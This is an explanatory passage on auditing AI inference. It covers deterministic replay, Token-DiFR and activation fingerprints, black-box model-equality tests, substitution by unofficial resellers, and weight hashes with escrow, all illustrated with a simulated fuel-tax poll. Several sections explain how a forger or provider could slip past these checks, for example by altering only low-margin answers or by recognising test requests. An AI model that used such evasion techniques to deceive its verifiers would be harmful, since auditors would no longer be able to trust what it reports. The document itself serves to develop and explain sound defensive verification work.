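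Even the deterministic modes do not always produce identical bits. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested them on two small open-weight models by comparing the full list of next-token scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, all four vLLM and SGLang configurations tested had mismatches in every kind of test. Many of these mismatches would not have changed a word of the output, but a checker who expected identical bits would have seen a failure.

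A model writes a reply one token at a time, but it can read a finished reply in a single pass, which is much faster and so the natural way to check one. Qin and colleagues tested whether writing and reading give the same results. On Llama 3.1 8B, one configuration of SGLang's deterministic mode gave matching results in every comparison between batches, but in only 3 of 384 comparisons between writing and reading. A checker who reads the reply in a single pass could therefore find differences in an honest run, even though both sides used the same deterministic mode. Vosti, an engine that Qin and colleagues built and partly verified by formal proof, gave matching results in all 5,488 of their comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

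Differences in hardware are harder to work around. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's commercial service, which relies on exact re-execution. Every output matched in 10,000 runs on Nvidia H100 GPUs, but none matched between an H100 and the older A100. But they compared a code computed from both the text and the model's internal scores. The scores differed by only about one part in ten million, so much of the text may well have been the same. They also traced some mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on error correction.

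As of late 2026, a checker can realistically ask for bit-for-bit identical results if it and the provider agree beforehand on the hardware, the software and a deterministic mode that someone has tested on that model. If the checker only gets involved after an ordinary commercial run, it has to accept a looser match.

### Four standards of agreement

| Standard | What has to agree | In the fuel-tax simulation |
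|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every token, and every internal score if the operator recorded them | All 1,000 replies match to the last character |
| Near-identical tokens | Almost every token, with close calls where they differ | A few replies differ because "support" and "oppose" were nearly tied |
| Same distribution | The spread of results over many runs | Both sets of runs average about 50% and vary by about 3 points |
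| Same conclusion | The claim that someone wants to act on | Both runs find a majority in favour |

Eglen's re-run of Report 9 produced identical files, while his re-run of Report 23 met only the standard of the same conclusion.

A strict standard is simple to apply and makes cheating almost impossible, but honest operators who used another type of GPU would fail it. A loose standard tolerates hardware differences but can also miss false reports. If the simulation gave 52% and a contractor reported 58%, the report would pass a test that requires only the same conclusion, since both figures are majorities. Comparing distributions is the right way to detect a lucky seed, and it is the option left to a checker without the weights, but many different processes can produce similar distributions. For a checker who has the weights and the seeds but not the provider's exact machines, requiring near-identical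 tokens is usually the best standard available.

### Replaying a simulation call by call

Suppose the citizens discuss the tax for ten rounds before they answer. The checker reruns the simulation with the original seeds, but in the first round a rounding difference changes one word of one message. Everyone who reads that message now has a different prompt, so their replies change too. After a few rounds the conversation is different, and the checker effectively has a new run instead of a replay. If each token independently had a 99% chance of matching, a 100-token message would match in full only 37% of the time, and thousands of messages would almost never all match. If the contractor reported 55% and the checker gets 51%, the gap could therefore arise without any manipulation.

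To avoid this, the contractor has to log every call to the model, with the exact prompt, the settings, the seed and the reply. The checter then gives the recorded prompt and reply to its own copy of the model and works out, at each position, which token the copy would have chosen given the recorded text up to that point. If the token at position 40 differs, the checker notes this but still uses the recorded token as context for position 41, so one mismatch does not affect later comparisons. Because the copy can process the whole reply in one pass, throughput is often three to five times as high as when it generates text.

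Besides checking the calls, the checker must run the contractor's program with the recorded replies in place of the model, because every reply in the log could be a genuine response to a loaded question. The program is ordinary code, so it should rebuild every prompt in the log exactly. If the contractor added a sentence to the prompts of 200 citizens, or removed hostile messages from the discussion, the rebuilt prompts will differ from the recorded ones. The checker then applies the published counting rule to the replies and sees whether the result matches the reported share.

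Alves and colleagues list what an operator should fix for each request so that someone can repeat it later: the packaged software, the type of GPU, the driver version, the rules for choosing tokens, the seed, and codes that identify any outside documents or tool outputs in the prompt. Outside material is easy to forget, but if the citizens read the day's petrol prices from a website, the log has to contain the prices as they saw them.

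Even if a log passes all these checks, the contractor may have produced twenty logs and reported only that one, so the earlier precautions against selective reporting are still necessary.

### Token-DiFR step by step

The remaining problem is deciding whether the mismatches in a log look like rounding or something worse. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) propose a test called Token-DiFR (token divergence from reference), which uses the random numbers from the original run.

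Many serving programs draw a token by the Gumbel-Max method. From the seed, the program generates a random number $g_i$ for every token *i* in the vocabulary, following a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution. It then chooses the token with the highest value of

$$z_i + T g_i$$

where $z_i$ is the model's score for the token and *T* the temperature. This gives each token exactly the probability in the formula for $p_i$ in the first section. All the chance is in the numbers $g_i$, and anyone with the seed and the sampling code can generate them again. If the seed and settings are right, the provider and the checker can then disagree only because they computed slightly different scores $z_i$.

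Take a citizen who is about to answer, with a temperature of 1. The scores and noise below are invented.

| Token | Score in the checker's copy | Gumbel noise from the seed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| support | 2.10 | 0.15 | 2.25 |
| oppose | 1.70 | 0.53 | 2.23 |
| unsure | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The checker's copy would choose "support". If the log also has "support", the margin is zero. If the log has "oppose", the margin is 2.25 − 2.23, or 0.02. A provider whose hardware computed 2.09 for "support" and 1.72 for "oppose" would honestly have got "oppose", by 2.25 to 2.24. If the log has "unsure", the margin is 2.35, which is far more than ordinary rounding would explain. In general, for a recorded token $t^*$ and the checker's own choice $\hat t$, the margin is

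$$\delta = (z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

Providers often exclude very unlikely tokens from the draw. If the log contains a token that the checker's settings would have excluded, its margin is infinite, so the checker caps it at a fixed maximum to keep a single token from dominating the result.

A single large margin is weak evidence of cheating, because honest runs also produce large margins. When Karvonen and colleagues ran the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly on an A100 and checked it on a newer H200, about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 4. The checker therefore averages the margins over hundreds or thousands of tokens and compares the average with a threshold. To set the threshold, the checker first runs the correct model on trusted hardware, preferably on several types of GPU, and measures the average in these honest runs. The threshold is then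 set at a value that honest runs exceed only rarely, say 1% of the time.

Which runs count as honest is partly a choice. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, another popular serving program produced deviations about as large as those from storing the model's working memory at lower precision. Karvonen and colleagues excluded that program from their honest group because a threshold loose enough to accept it would also have accepted the lower-precision memory.

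### What Token-DiFR detects

Karvonen and colleagues say that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the checker, although their table lists 97% for Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100. Token-DiFR distinguished a 4-bit quantized version of that model from the pooled honest runs with an AUROC above 0.999, using 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. When they counted only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%, the AUROC at 300 tokens fell to 0.977, but the separation was essentially perfect with 1,000 tokens.

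The share of matching tokens would have been a poor test by itself. A run with the wrong seed still matched on 85% of tokens, presumably because most words in a sentence have only one likely continuation. A run at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 matched on 99%, more than the honest run on the A100. The run at 1.1 used the same type of GPU as the checker, and changing the temperature altered fewer tokens than changing the GPU did.

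This is also where Token-DiFR is weakest. The AUROC for the small temperature change on Qwen3-30B-A3B was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens when the comparison group included honest runs from both types of GPU, and detection was no better than guessing if the checker allowed fewer than 1% false alarms. When provider and checker used the same type of GPU and the same software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. This weakness may not matter much for the fuel tax. If every citizen's score for "support" is 0.4 higher than for "oppose", raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers support from 59.9% to 59.0%.

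Cross-entropy, a simpler measure, does detect the temperature change across GPU types. It measures how improbable the recorded tokens are, on average, under the checker's copy of the model, and it rises when someone raises the temperature. It needs no seed, but a provider can manipulate it. When Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a quantized model's temperature until the average matched the expected value, cross-entropy hardly detected the quantized model, while Token-DiFR still did. Both measures take little computation once the checker has the scores, so the checker can use both.

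A small number of edits in important places can also have little effect on the average. Suppose each reply is 100 tokens long, and an employee of the contractor changes 80 of the 1,000 answers in the log from "oppose" to "support", which raises support by eight points. With the same difference of 0.4 between the scores and a temperature of 1, the altered answers would have an average margin of about 1.3. This adds only 0.001 to the average over all 100,000 tokens, which is small compared with the average of 0.02 in the honest A100 run of Qwen3-30B-A3B. It adds 0.10 to the average over the 1,000 tokens that state the answers, which would stand out, so the checker should test those tokens separately.

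A more careful forger would alter only the 80 answers with the smallest margins, about 0.17 each. These would add just 0.014 to the average over all the answers, so the margins alone might not reveal the forgery. But 80 mismatches in 1,000 answers is a lot, and all of them would favour the tax, whereas rounding should move roughly as many answers towards the tax as against it. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a bug that affected 1% of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average missed one form of the bug, while a measure that gave weight only to rare, large margins detected it reliably from 10,000 tokens.

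In November 2025 they also tried the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public, using a temperature of zero so that no seed was necessary. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, which it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, wrapped the user's text in an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. Their high scores showed that they were following another specification, but a person had to read the details to find an innocent reason.

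A dishonest provider could serve the proper model at temperature zero and a cheaper one for everything else. To check ordinary traffic, the checker needs the provider to let customers set the seed and to disclose how it draws tokens. Some providers also speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens that the large one accepts or rejects. Karvonen and colleagues sketch how to extend the test to this method but have not tried it.

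### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

Matching tokens are weak evidence that the provider ran the original model, because a quantized model usually picks the same token. However, the thousands of numbers a quantized model computes to produce each token differ slightly from the original's for every token. If the provider records some of these numbers, the checker can compare them with those from its own copy.

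The two methods compress the record differently. TOPLOC, an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the model's final layer. Activation-DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues present alongside Token-DiFR, keeps a few weighted sums of all the numbers, for example eight, with random weights. The provider and the checker derive the weights from a shared seed, and the checker measures the distance between its sums and the provider's. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random sums of this kind roughly preserve distances if there are enough of them.

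With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. Activation-DiFR generally matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. For example, to detect lower precision in the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B with an AUROC of at least 0.999, it needed 0.31 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 0.63. Unlike Token-DiFR, Activation-DiFR requires the provider to modify its software to save the fingerprints.

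Neither fingerprint shows that the model chose the text. A contractor could write "I support the tax" by hand, have the correct model read the sentence, and save the internal activity. The checker's copy would read the same sentence and produce the same fingerprint. All 80 forged answers in the example above would pass if the forger computed new fingerprints for them. Token-DiFR can detect the forgery because it compares each token with the one the seed should have produced.

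Fingerprints do work against a provider that tries to save money by generating text with a cheaper model. The provider has to run the full model over the text to produce a valid fingerprint, so the substitution saves nothing. A ministry worried about both fraud and cheap substitutes would want both kinds of test.

### Spot checks and false alarms

A checker can replay a simulation of 1,000 citizens in full, since Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens. For a provider that answers millions of requests a day, they recommend checking a random sample. Suppose someone has altered a fraction *f* of the outputs and every check recognises an altered output. The probability that *n* random checks find at least one is

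$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of a run is altered, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one alteration. If only 0.1% is altered, that chance falls to 26%, and the checker needs about 3,000 checks to bring it back to 95%.

In a simulation, the number of checks needed depends on how far the contractor has to move the result. To raise support by eight points, the contractor must alter at least 80 of the 1,000 answers, and 36 random checks will find at least one of them with 95% probability. If the true result is 499 in favour, altering two answers is enough to create a majority. The checker would then have to examine about 780 answers to have the same chance of finding one, so it may as well check all 1,000 when the result is close.

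In either case, the contractor must hand over the complete log before it learns which outputs the checker will pick. Otherwise it can limit its tampering to outputs that won't be checked.

The calculation also assumes that checks never flag an honest output. If each check instead gives a false alarm 1% of the time, 300 checks of an honest provider produce three alarms on average. They produce at least one alarm 95% of the time, the same rate at which the perfect checks caught the cheat, so a single alarm is almost no evidence of cheating. If someone has altered 1% of the outputs, the expected number of alarms rises from three to six. A checker who accuses a provider only after seven or more alarms would wrongly accuse about 3% of honest providers but catch the cheat only about 39% of the time. With 3,000 checks, the expected numbers are 30 and 60, and the checker could catch more than 99%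 of cheats while wrongly accusing a similar share of honest providers as before.

More checks help to determine whether a provider cheats at all, but they do not show which outputs it altered. Suppose a provider serves a million outputs a day, someone has altered 100 of them, and an automatic system checks every one with the same 1% false-alarm rate. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, about 10,000 of them false. Short outputs make this worse, because Token-DiFR needs hundreds of tokens to detect even 4-bit quantization and a citizen's answer may have only five. Karvonen and colleagues note that the result of a test over 5,000 to 10,000 tokens applies to the whole batch, not to any single reply in it.

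The checker can reduce the false alarms by rerunning the 10,100 flagged outputs on the same type of GPU and comparing the bits. An honest output should match exactly, provided that the original run used a deterministic mode and the provider recorded its hardware and software. Rerunning only the flagged outputs takes about 1% of the computation needed to rerun the whole day's work.

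## Checking a remote model by its answers alone

A checker needs the model's weights to replay a log, and also needs the seed to use Token-DiFR. If the contractor sent its prompts to a commercial provider, the checker may have neither. The checker can still send its own requests to the same service and use the returned text to test whether the promised model wrote it.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, treat this as a comparison of two probability distributions. The promised model answers a prompt *x* with a text *y* with a certain probability, and the service does so with a probability that may differ. The checker tests the hypothesis that

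$$P_{\text{served}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{promised}}(y \mid x)$$

for the prompts it cares about. It cannot see either distribution, so it draws a sample of answers from each and compares them, which statisticians call a two-sample test. The sample from the promised model has to come from a source the checker trusts. For an open-weight model, this can be the checker's own copy. For a closed model, it is usually the developer's official service, which helps if the contractor bought access from a reseller. If the contractor bought it from the developer itself, the checker has nothing independent to compare the service with.

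In the simplest version, the checker asks the 1,000 artificial citizens the fuel-tax question twice, once through the provider and once through the trusted source. If the answers are independent, chance alone makes the two shares in favour differ with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 points. The checker would therefore notice a substitute model that moved support by ten points, but not one that moved it by two. More sensitive tests use more of the text of the answers.

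### Distances between sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The checker sends each prompt several times to both sources and compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources should agree as often as answers from the same source. The distance between the two sets is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

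$$\text{MMD}^2 = A_{pp} + A_{ss} - 2A_{ps}$$

where $A_{pp}$ is the average agreement between two answers from the promised model, $A_{ss}$ the average between two served answers, and $A_{ps}$ the average between one of each.

With two possible one-word answers, the promised model might answer "support" 60% of the time and the served model 70%. Two answers from the promised model then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two from the served model with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.54. The distance is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. It would be zero if both models answered "support" equally often. With longer answers, every position adds to the comparison.

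To test whether chance could explain the distance between the two sets of answers, the checker pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets of the original sizes and computes the distance again. It does this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, it rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, and 11 failed. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, calls this result the central empirical motivation for later work on auditing. A service can fail without its provider cheating, because any change to the distribution of text can cause a failure, including one that comes from a different template or lower numerical precision.

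### Ranking a served answer

Model Equality Testing needs repeated answers to the same prompt, and a provider might notice the repetition. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids request patterns that would reveal the check. But it requires a local copy of the authentic model, so it works only for models with open weights.

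Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, describe a version that sends each prompt to the provider once and generates 100 reference answers on the local copy. The checker gives every answer a score, which is higher the further down the copy's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens stood. It then works out the served answer's position among the *m* reference answers:

$$u = \frac{a + U(b+1)}{m+1}$$

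Here *a* is the number of reference answers with a lower score, *b* the number with the same score, and *U* a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.

Suppose, to keep the example small, that one citizen has nine reference answers, which score 0.21, 0.25, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.60, and that the served answer scores 0.44. Seven reference answers score lower and none scores the same, so *u* is (7 + *U*)/10, which is between 0.7 and 0.8. The checker can't conclude anything from this one value, because an honest provider's *u* is equally likely to fall in any tenth of the range from 0 to 1.

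Over 200 prompts, an honest provider should have about 20 answers in the highest tenth of ranks, with a standard deviation of 4.2. A substitute tends to write text that is unlikely under the promised model, so perhaps 30% of its answers would rank in that tenth. If the provider used the substitute for every request, there would be about 60 such answers, enough for the checker to be confident that something was wrong. If it used the substitute for one request in ten, the expected number would be 24, which could easily be chance. The full test compares all the ranks with a uniform distribution, but substituting only some answers weakens it in the same way.

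Honest providers choose their own temperatures, cut-offs for unlikely tokens, default prompts and penalties for repetition. Mei and colleagues found that the problem gets worse once the checker allows for these differences. They generated answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and set each test's threshold so that at most about 5% of honest audits would fail under any configuration. With these thresholds and 200 requests, neither the rank test nor Model Equality Testing had any power to detect a provider that substituted another model for 10% of its answers.

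API-TAIL, a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, first estimates the temperature at which the served answers as a whole look most typical of the promised model. It then counts the individual answers that still look very unlikely. This helps distinguish a change of settings, which affects the whole batch, from a substitute model, which leaves a few odd answers. In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type, API-TAIL detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 ordinary services. In one setting, however, it almost always failed to detect substitution by the previous release of the same model. TokenRhythm adapted the rival tests itself, so the comparison with them needs independent confirmation.

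### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner's test is much cheaper and works because language models are bad at choosing at random. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 53. He gave 165 models ten such tasks, including picking a colour, naming a city and flipping a coin, in four languages, and the 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

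For each task and language, he compares two models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if their distributions of answers are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The distance between the models is the average over all 40 combinations. The checker collects a reference fingerprint from a service it trusts and accepts the provider's claim if the distance is small enough.

The checker would reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of impostors at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. With only eight of the 40 combinations, or about 120 requests, the error rate rises to 10.6%. That is low for such a small test, but too high to justify accusing anyone. Even at 7.3%, about 41% of accusations would be wrong if one service in ten were false.

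The error rate would probably be higher in practice. For the genuine cases, Bruckner compared two halves of the same collection of answers. When he compared a model with a reference from another provider, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. For ten of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The impostors were mostly unrelated models, whereas a provider that wants to save money may choose a close relative or a quantized copy. Bruckner excluded models that always reason before they answer, so the method would not cover simulations that use them.

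### Unofficial services in published research

Substitution seems to be common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not offer it. They searched the code published with research papers and found 17 such services in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of the papers. People who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

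Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services closely between September and December 2025, with eight models on each. They used LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a few questions designed for that purpose. In 11 of the 24 cases, LLMmap identified a model other than the advertised one. On two services, the model advertised as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Two services that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to serve the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, so not every mismatch was an obvious downgrade, though LLMmap may have confused the two.

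The study's largest drop in performance was 47.21 percentage points, on a test of medical knowledge where Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap identified the model on all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so someone who checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop. Either LLMmap was wrong or the resellers ran the right model in a way that damaged its answers, for example with different settings.

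Zhang and colleagues also applied Model Equality Testing, which agreed with LLMmap in 40 of 54 comparisons. On services whose true models they knew, LLMmap was right 96.0% of the time and Model Equality Testing 88.3%. The high failure rate is therefore unlikely to result from one bad test, although data from three resellers over four months are weak evidence about established hosting companies. A ministry would be unlikely to approve an anonymous reseller, but it can refuse one only if the specification names the provider.

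### A developer's check on its hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, tests the companies that host them. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, users had complained of odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced many of these scores to wrong settings, but then found widespread differences between its own service and those of other hosts.

Its first tool, the K2 Vendor Verifier, focused on tool calls, in which a model asks a program to do something such as look up a price. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a checker sends Moonshot's fixed set of requests to a host and compares the host's tool calls with those of the official service. EvalScope's version uses 2,000 requests and measures how closely the host's decisions to call a tool match the official ones, and whether each call has the right format.

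Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results for the model Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. The official service made 1,958 tool calls, and the hosting company Fireworks made 1,703, about 13% fewer. Every call from both services had the right format, so a test of format alone would have shown no difference between them.

Moonshot published a broader Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside a later model, Kimi K2.6. The table lists its six tests and the scores Moonshot reported for its own service.

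| Test | What it checks | Official service |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the right settings, such as temperature | – |
| OCRBench | Handling of images, in a five-minute trial | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro | Preparation of varied images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | Long mathematical answers, which can expose memory faults and quantization | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | When the model calls a tool, and in what format | Reported separately |
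| SWE-Bench | Programming with tools | Not in the announcement |

The announcement gives no scores for other hosts but promises a public leaderboard. A full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Moonshot is an interested party because it competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* covers the verifier and also promotes the official service. Moonshot also chose the tests and uses its own service as the standard. Hosts can run most of the tests themselves and dispute the results, but they cannot do this for the programming test, which Moonshot has not released.

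A host can also score poorly without having substituted another model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2's published weights with the vLLM program. The first results on Moonshot's verifier were so bad that the engineer called the performance "broken". A ministry that saw such results would have good reason to use another host, but not to accuse this one of fraud.

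Most of Moonshot's tests cover abilities that the artificial citizens don't use, such as reading images and writing software. The ministry could apply the same method to the simulation's own prompts and compare the host's answers with the official ones.

### Subtle and selective substitution

Cai and colleagues conclude that tests based on text alone are unreliable when the substitution is subtle or selective. A quantized copy's text can be very hard to distinguish from the original's. A provider can also mix a few substituted answers with many genuine ones, or recognise a well-known test and send its requests to the promised model. Asking the model for its name does not help much, because the provider can instruct it what to answer. Token probabilities are better evidence, but many providers do not disclose them. Cai and colleagues therefore discuss hardware that certifies which program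 ran.

Checkers can make selective substitution harder. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each audit and mixing them with ordinary traffic, although he has not tested whether the fingerprints survive rewording. In a simulation, a better option is to invent new citizens from the same template and ask them about the fuel tax, so that the checker's requests look like all the others.

Using the simulation's prompts also tests the model on the questions that matter to the ministry. A quantized copy that answers the fuel-tax question almost exactly as the original does may escape detection, but it will also hardly change the 58% result. A result close to 50% would be less safe, because even a small change could reverse the majority.

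### Honest services that look false

The opposite error is to accuse an honest provider. Many providers add their own system prompt, a general instruction placed ahead of the user's text. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *AgentProv* on five small open-weight models. They changed only the system prompt, not the weights or settings, so every rejection was a false alarm about the model's identity. The table shows how many of the five models each test rejected.

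| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Customer-service instructions of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AgentProv, the researchers' own test, checks a model by the tools it picks, not by the wording of its answers. The checker offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. The checker does this 50 times in each of 20 situations, typically for less than a dollar, and compares the choices with those of a reference model. Training gives each model its own preferences, which a short system prompt seldom changes. AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in a set of 36, as did the other two tests.

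Wang and colleagues then tested nine commercial services. AgentProv accepted seven of them, the rank-based test two, and Model Equality Testing one. Nobody outside the providers knows which models ran, so these results cannot show which test was right. In two trials with OpenAI models, AgentProv no longer detected a cheaper substitute when the genuine model answered half of the requests.

AgentProv's tolerance has a drawback for simulations. An instruction to be cheerful and positive might not affect the choice between email services but still make artificial citizens more favourable to a tax. The provider would be serving the promised model, but the run would not follow the specification. What Wang and colleagues count as a false alarm could be a useful warning for the ministry. If a service fails the text test but passes AgentProv, the prompt or settings have most likely changed, and the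 checker can ask the provider about it. The checker can also compare the number of prompt tokens on the provider's bill with its own count. Extra tokens suggest a hidden instruction. When Wang and colleagues did this for 75 services, 44% deviated from the model's official template.

Long conversations can cause false alarms too. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, compared the answers that nine models gave late in a conversation with reference answers from fresh conversations. Model Equality Testing rejected each of the nine honest models in at least 55% of repetitions. When asked for a random digit, Gemma chose 3 in 94% of cases in fresh conversations, but chose 7 in 77% of cases after a long one. Tian's remedy is to give the reference model the same conversation history. With this change, a rank test wrongly rejected 5.6% of honest sessions on two closed models and detected 81% of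 substituted ones after four replies. If the citizens discuss the fuel tax for ten rounds, the checker has to collect its reference answers with the same ten rounds in the prompt.

### Faults in the official service

All of these comparisons assume that the reference model is working properly. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), three infrastructure bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. One of them affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company's status page, quoted in Willison's *9th September 2025* (2025). Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that a routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The company attributed none of the bugs to heavy demand.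 InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that running the service on three hardware platforms is difficult.

A checker who collected reference answers on 31 August could have found that an honest reseller's service differed from the official one, and wrongly blamed the reseller. An honest contractor who ran a simulation through the official service that day could have received degraded answers that a mirror run in October would not have reproduced.

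Collecting reference answers on several days makes a temporary fault easier to notice. A second authorised host can also help, though its answers may differ for unrelated reasons. Bruckner measured a distance of 0.392 between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI, not far below the median of 0.463 for pairs of different models.

### Testing in June a run made in March

Suppose the contractor ran the fuel-tax simulation in March and the checker tests the provider in June. A pass shows that in June the service answered the checker's prompts much as the promised model would. It does not show which model produced the 58%, because the provider could have used a cheaper one in March or only for the contractor's account. A failure would not prove that the contractor did anything wrong, since the provider may have changed the service after March.

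If the contractor kept the replies and the model has open weights, the checker can rank the recorded replies against new reference answers. This could expose a log full of another model's text. If the log passes, the checker knows that the replies are typical of the promised model, but not that they came from the provider in March, because the contractor could have generated them later on a different machine.

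The checker learns more if it tests the service during the run. With the contractor's cooperation, it can send 200 test requests through the same account, scattered at random among the real ones. If the provider used a cheaper model for 10% of all requests, that model would answer about 20 of the test requests, and API-TAIL would often detect the substitution. At 1%, it would answer about two, which is probably too few to notice. But in a simple survey of 1,000 citizens, a substitute that answers 1% of the requests can change the reported share by at most one percentage point.

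## Proving which model ran without handing it over

If the developer could show that the contractor's 58% came from one particular file of weights, the ministry would have much better evidence than tests of a service's answers can provide. Developers of proprietary models rarely give that file to outsiders, so they have to prove the connection without sharing it.

### What a published hash fixes

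The developer can begin by publishing a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model, just as a contractor can commit to its seeds and its rule for combining runs. The weights may fill hundreds of gigabytes, but the hash is only about 64 characters long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

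Short files need extra protection because their contents can be guessed. If the contractor committed only to a whole-number percentage, anyone could compute the codes for all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. The contractor therefore adds a long random string to the file before computing the code, and later reveals both the file and the string.

Because the template and system prompt can also change a model's answers, the developer should publish hashes of both, and of the serving software, along with the hash of the weights. A quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision, has an entirely different hash from the original even if it gives nearly the same answers, so a hash can show that two files differ but not by how much.

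Users can already identify some ordinary software this way. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. The publisher can add a software bill of materials, which lists every component with its hash. Two users can then confirm they have the same program, and either can trace it back to human-readable source code.

Users of hosted models usually can't verify which model ran. A customer who asks for "Model 4.5" in March and again in June has only the provider's word that the same weights were used both times. A published hash would help, but it would be weaker than a reproducible build. Retraining a large model is expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights, so the hash would identify the file without showing what data or instructions went into it.

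Publishing a model's weights or hash does not prove that the provider runs that model. If a social network released the weights of its recommendation model, spammers could study them to get more attention, but outsiders still could not tell whether the network was using those weights to choose posts. A provider could also publish the hash of one model and serve another. A checker needs evidence that the replies came from the model with the published hash.

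### Escrow and retired models

Developers face the same difficulty when they test their own models for safety. Before a release, a developer may publish a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough to use, and invite outsiders to test its claims. But readers cannot confirm that the testers used the version customers now get, or that the transcripts are complete.

A proposal from August 2026 addresses this in three steps. First, the developer adds a hash to the name of each version it deploys and serves that version deterministically so that it can be replayed. Second, it runs the safety tests in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program it ran, and keeps complete transcripts with hashes of the inputs. Third, it puts an identical copy of the model in escrow, with a release schedule fixed in advance. The schedule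 might, for example, release the copy once freely available models surpass it in every dangerous ability the developer tracks. After the release, anyone could compare the copy with the hash and replay the tests.

The same steps would work for the fuel-tax simulation. The contractor would put the hash in its specification, the provider would record the 1,000 replies in a sealed processor, and critics could replay them once the copy became public. By then the tax might have been in force for years, so escrow deters cheating more than it protects the decision. Someone also has to judge whether public models have caught up, and the developer has a commercial reason to say they have not.

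The transcripts may also be incomplete, because a sealed processor can certify what happened within a run but cannot show that nobody made other runs elsewhere. A contractor who made twenty runs and submitted only the best would have a valid certificate for it. The ministry would still need the earlier precautions against selective reporting, such as seeds from a public lottery.

Escrow is most useful for retired models, which outsiders could not otherwise re-run. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs only two terabytes. The escrow agent must also keep the serving software and a record of the hardware, because another type of GPU gives slightly different scores.

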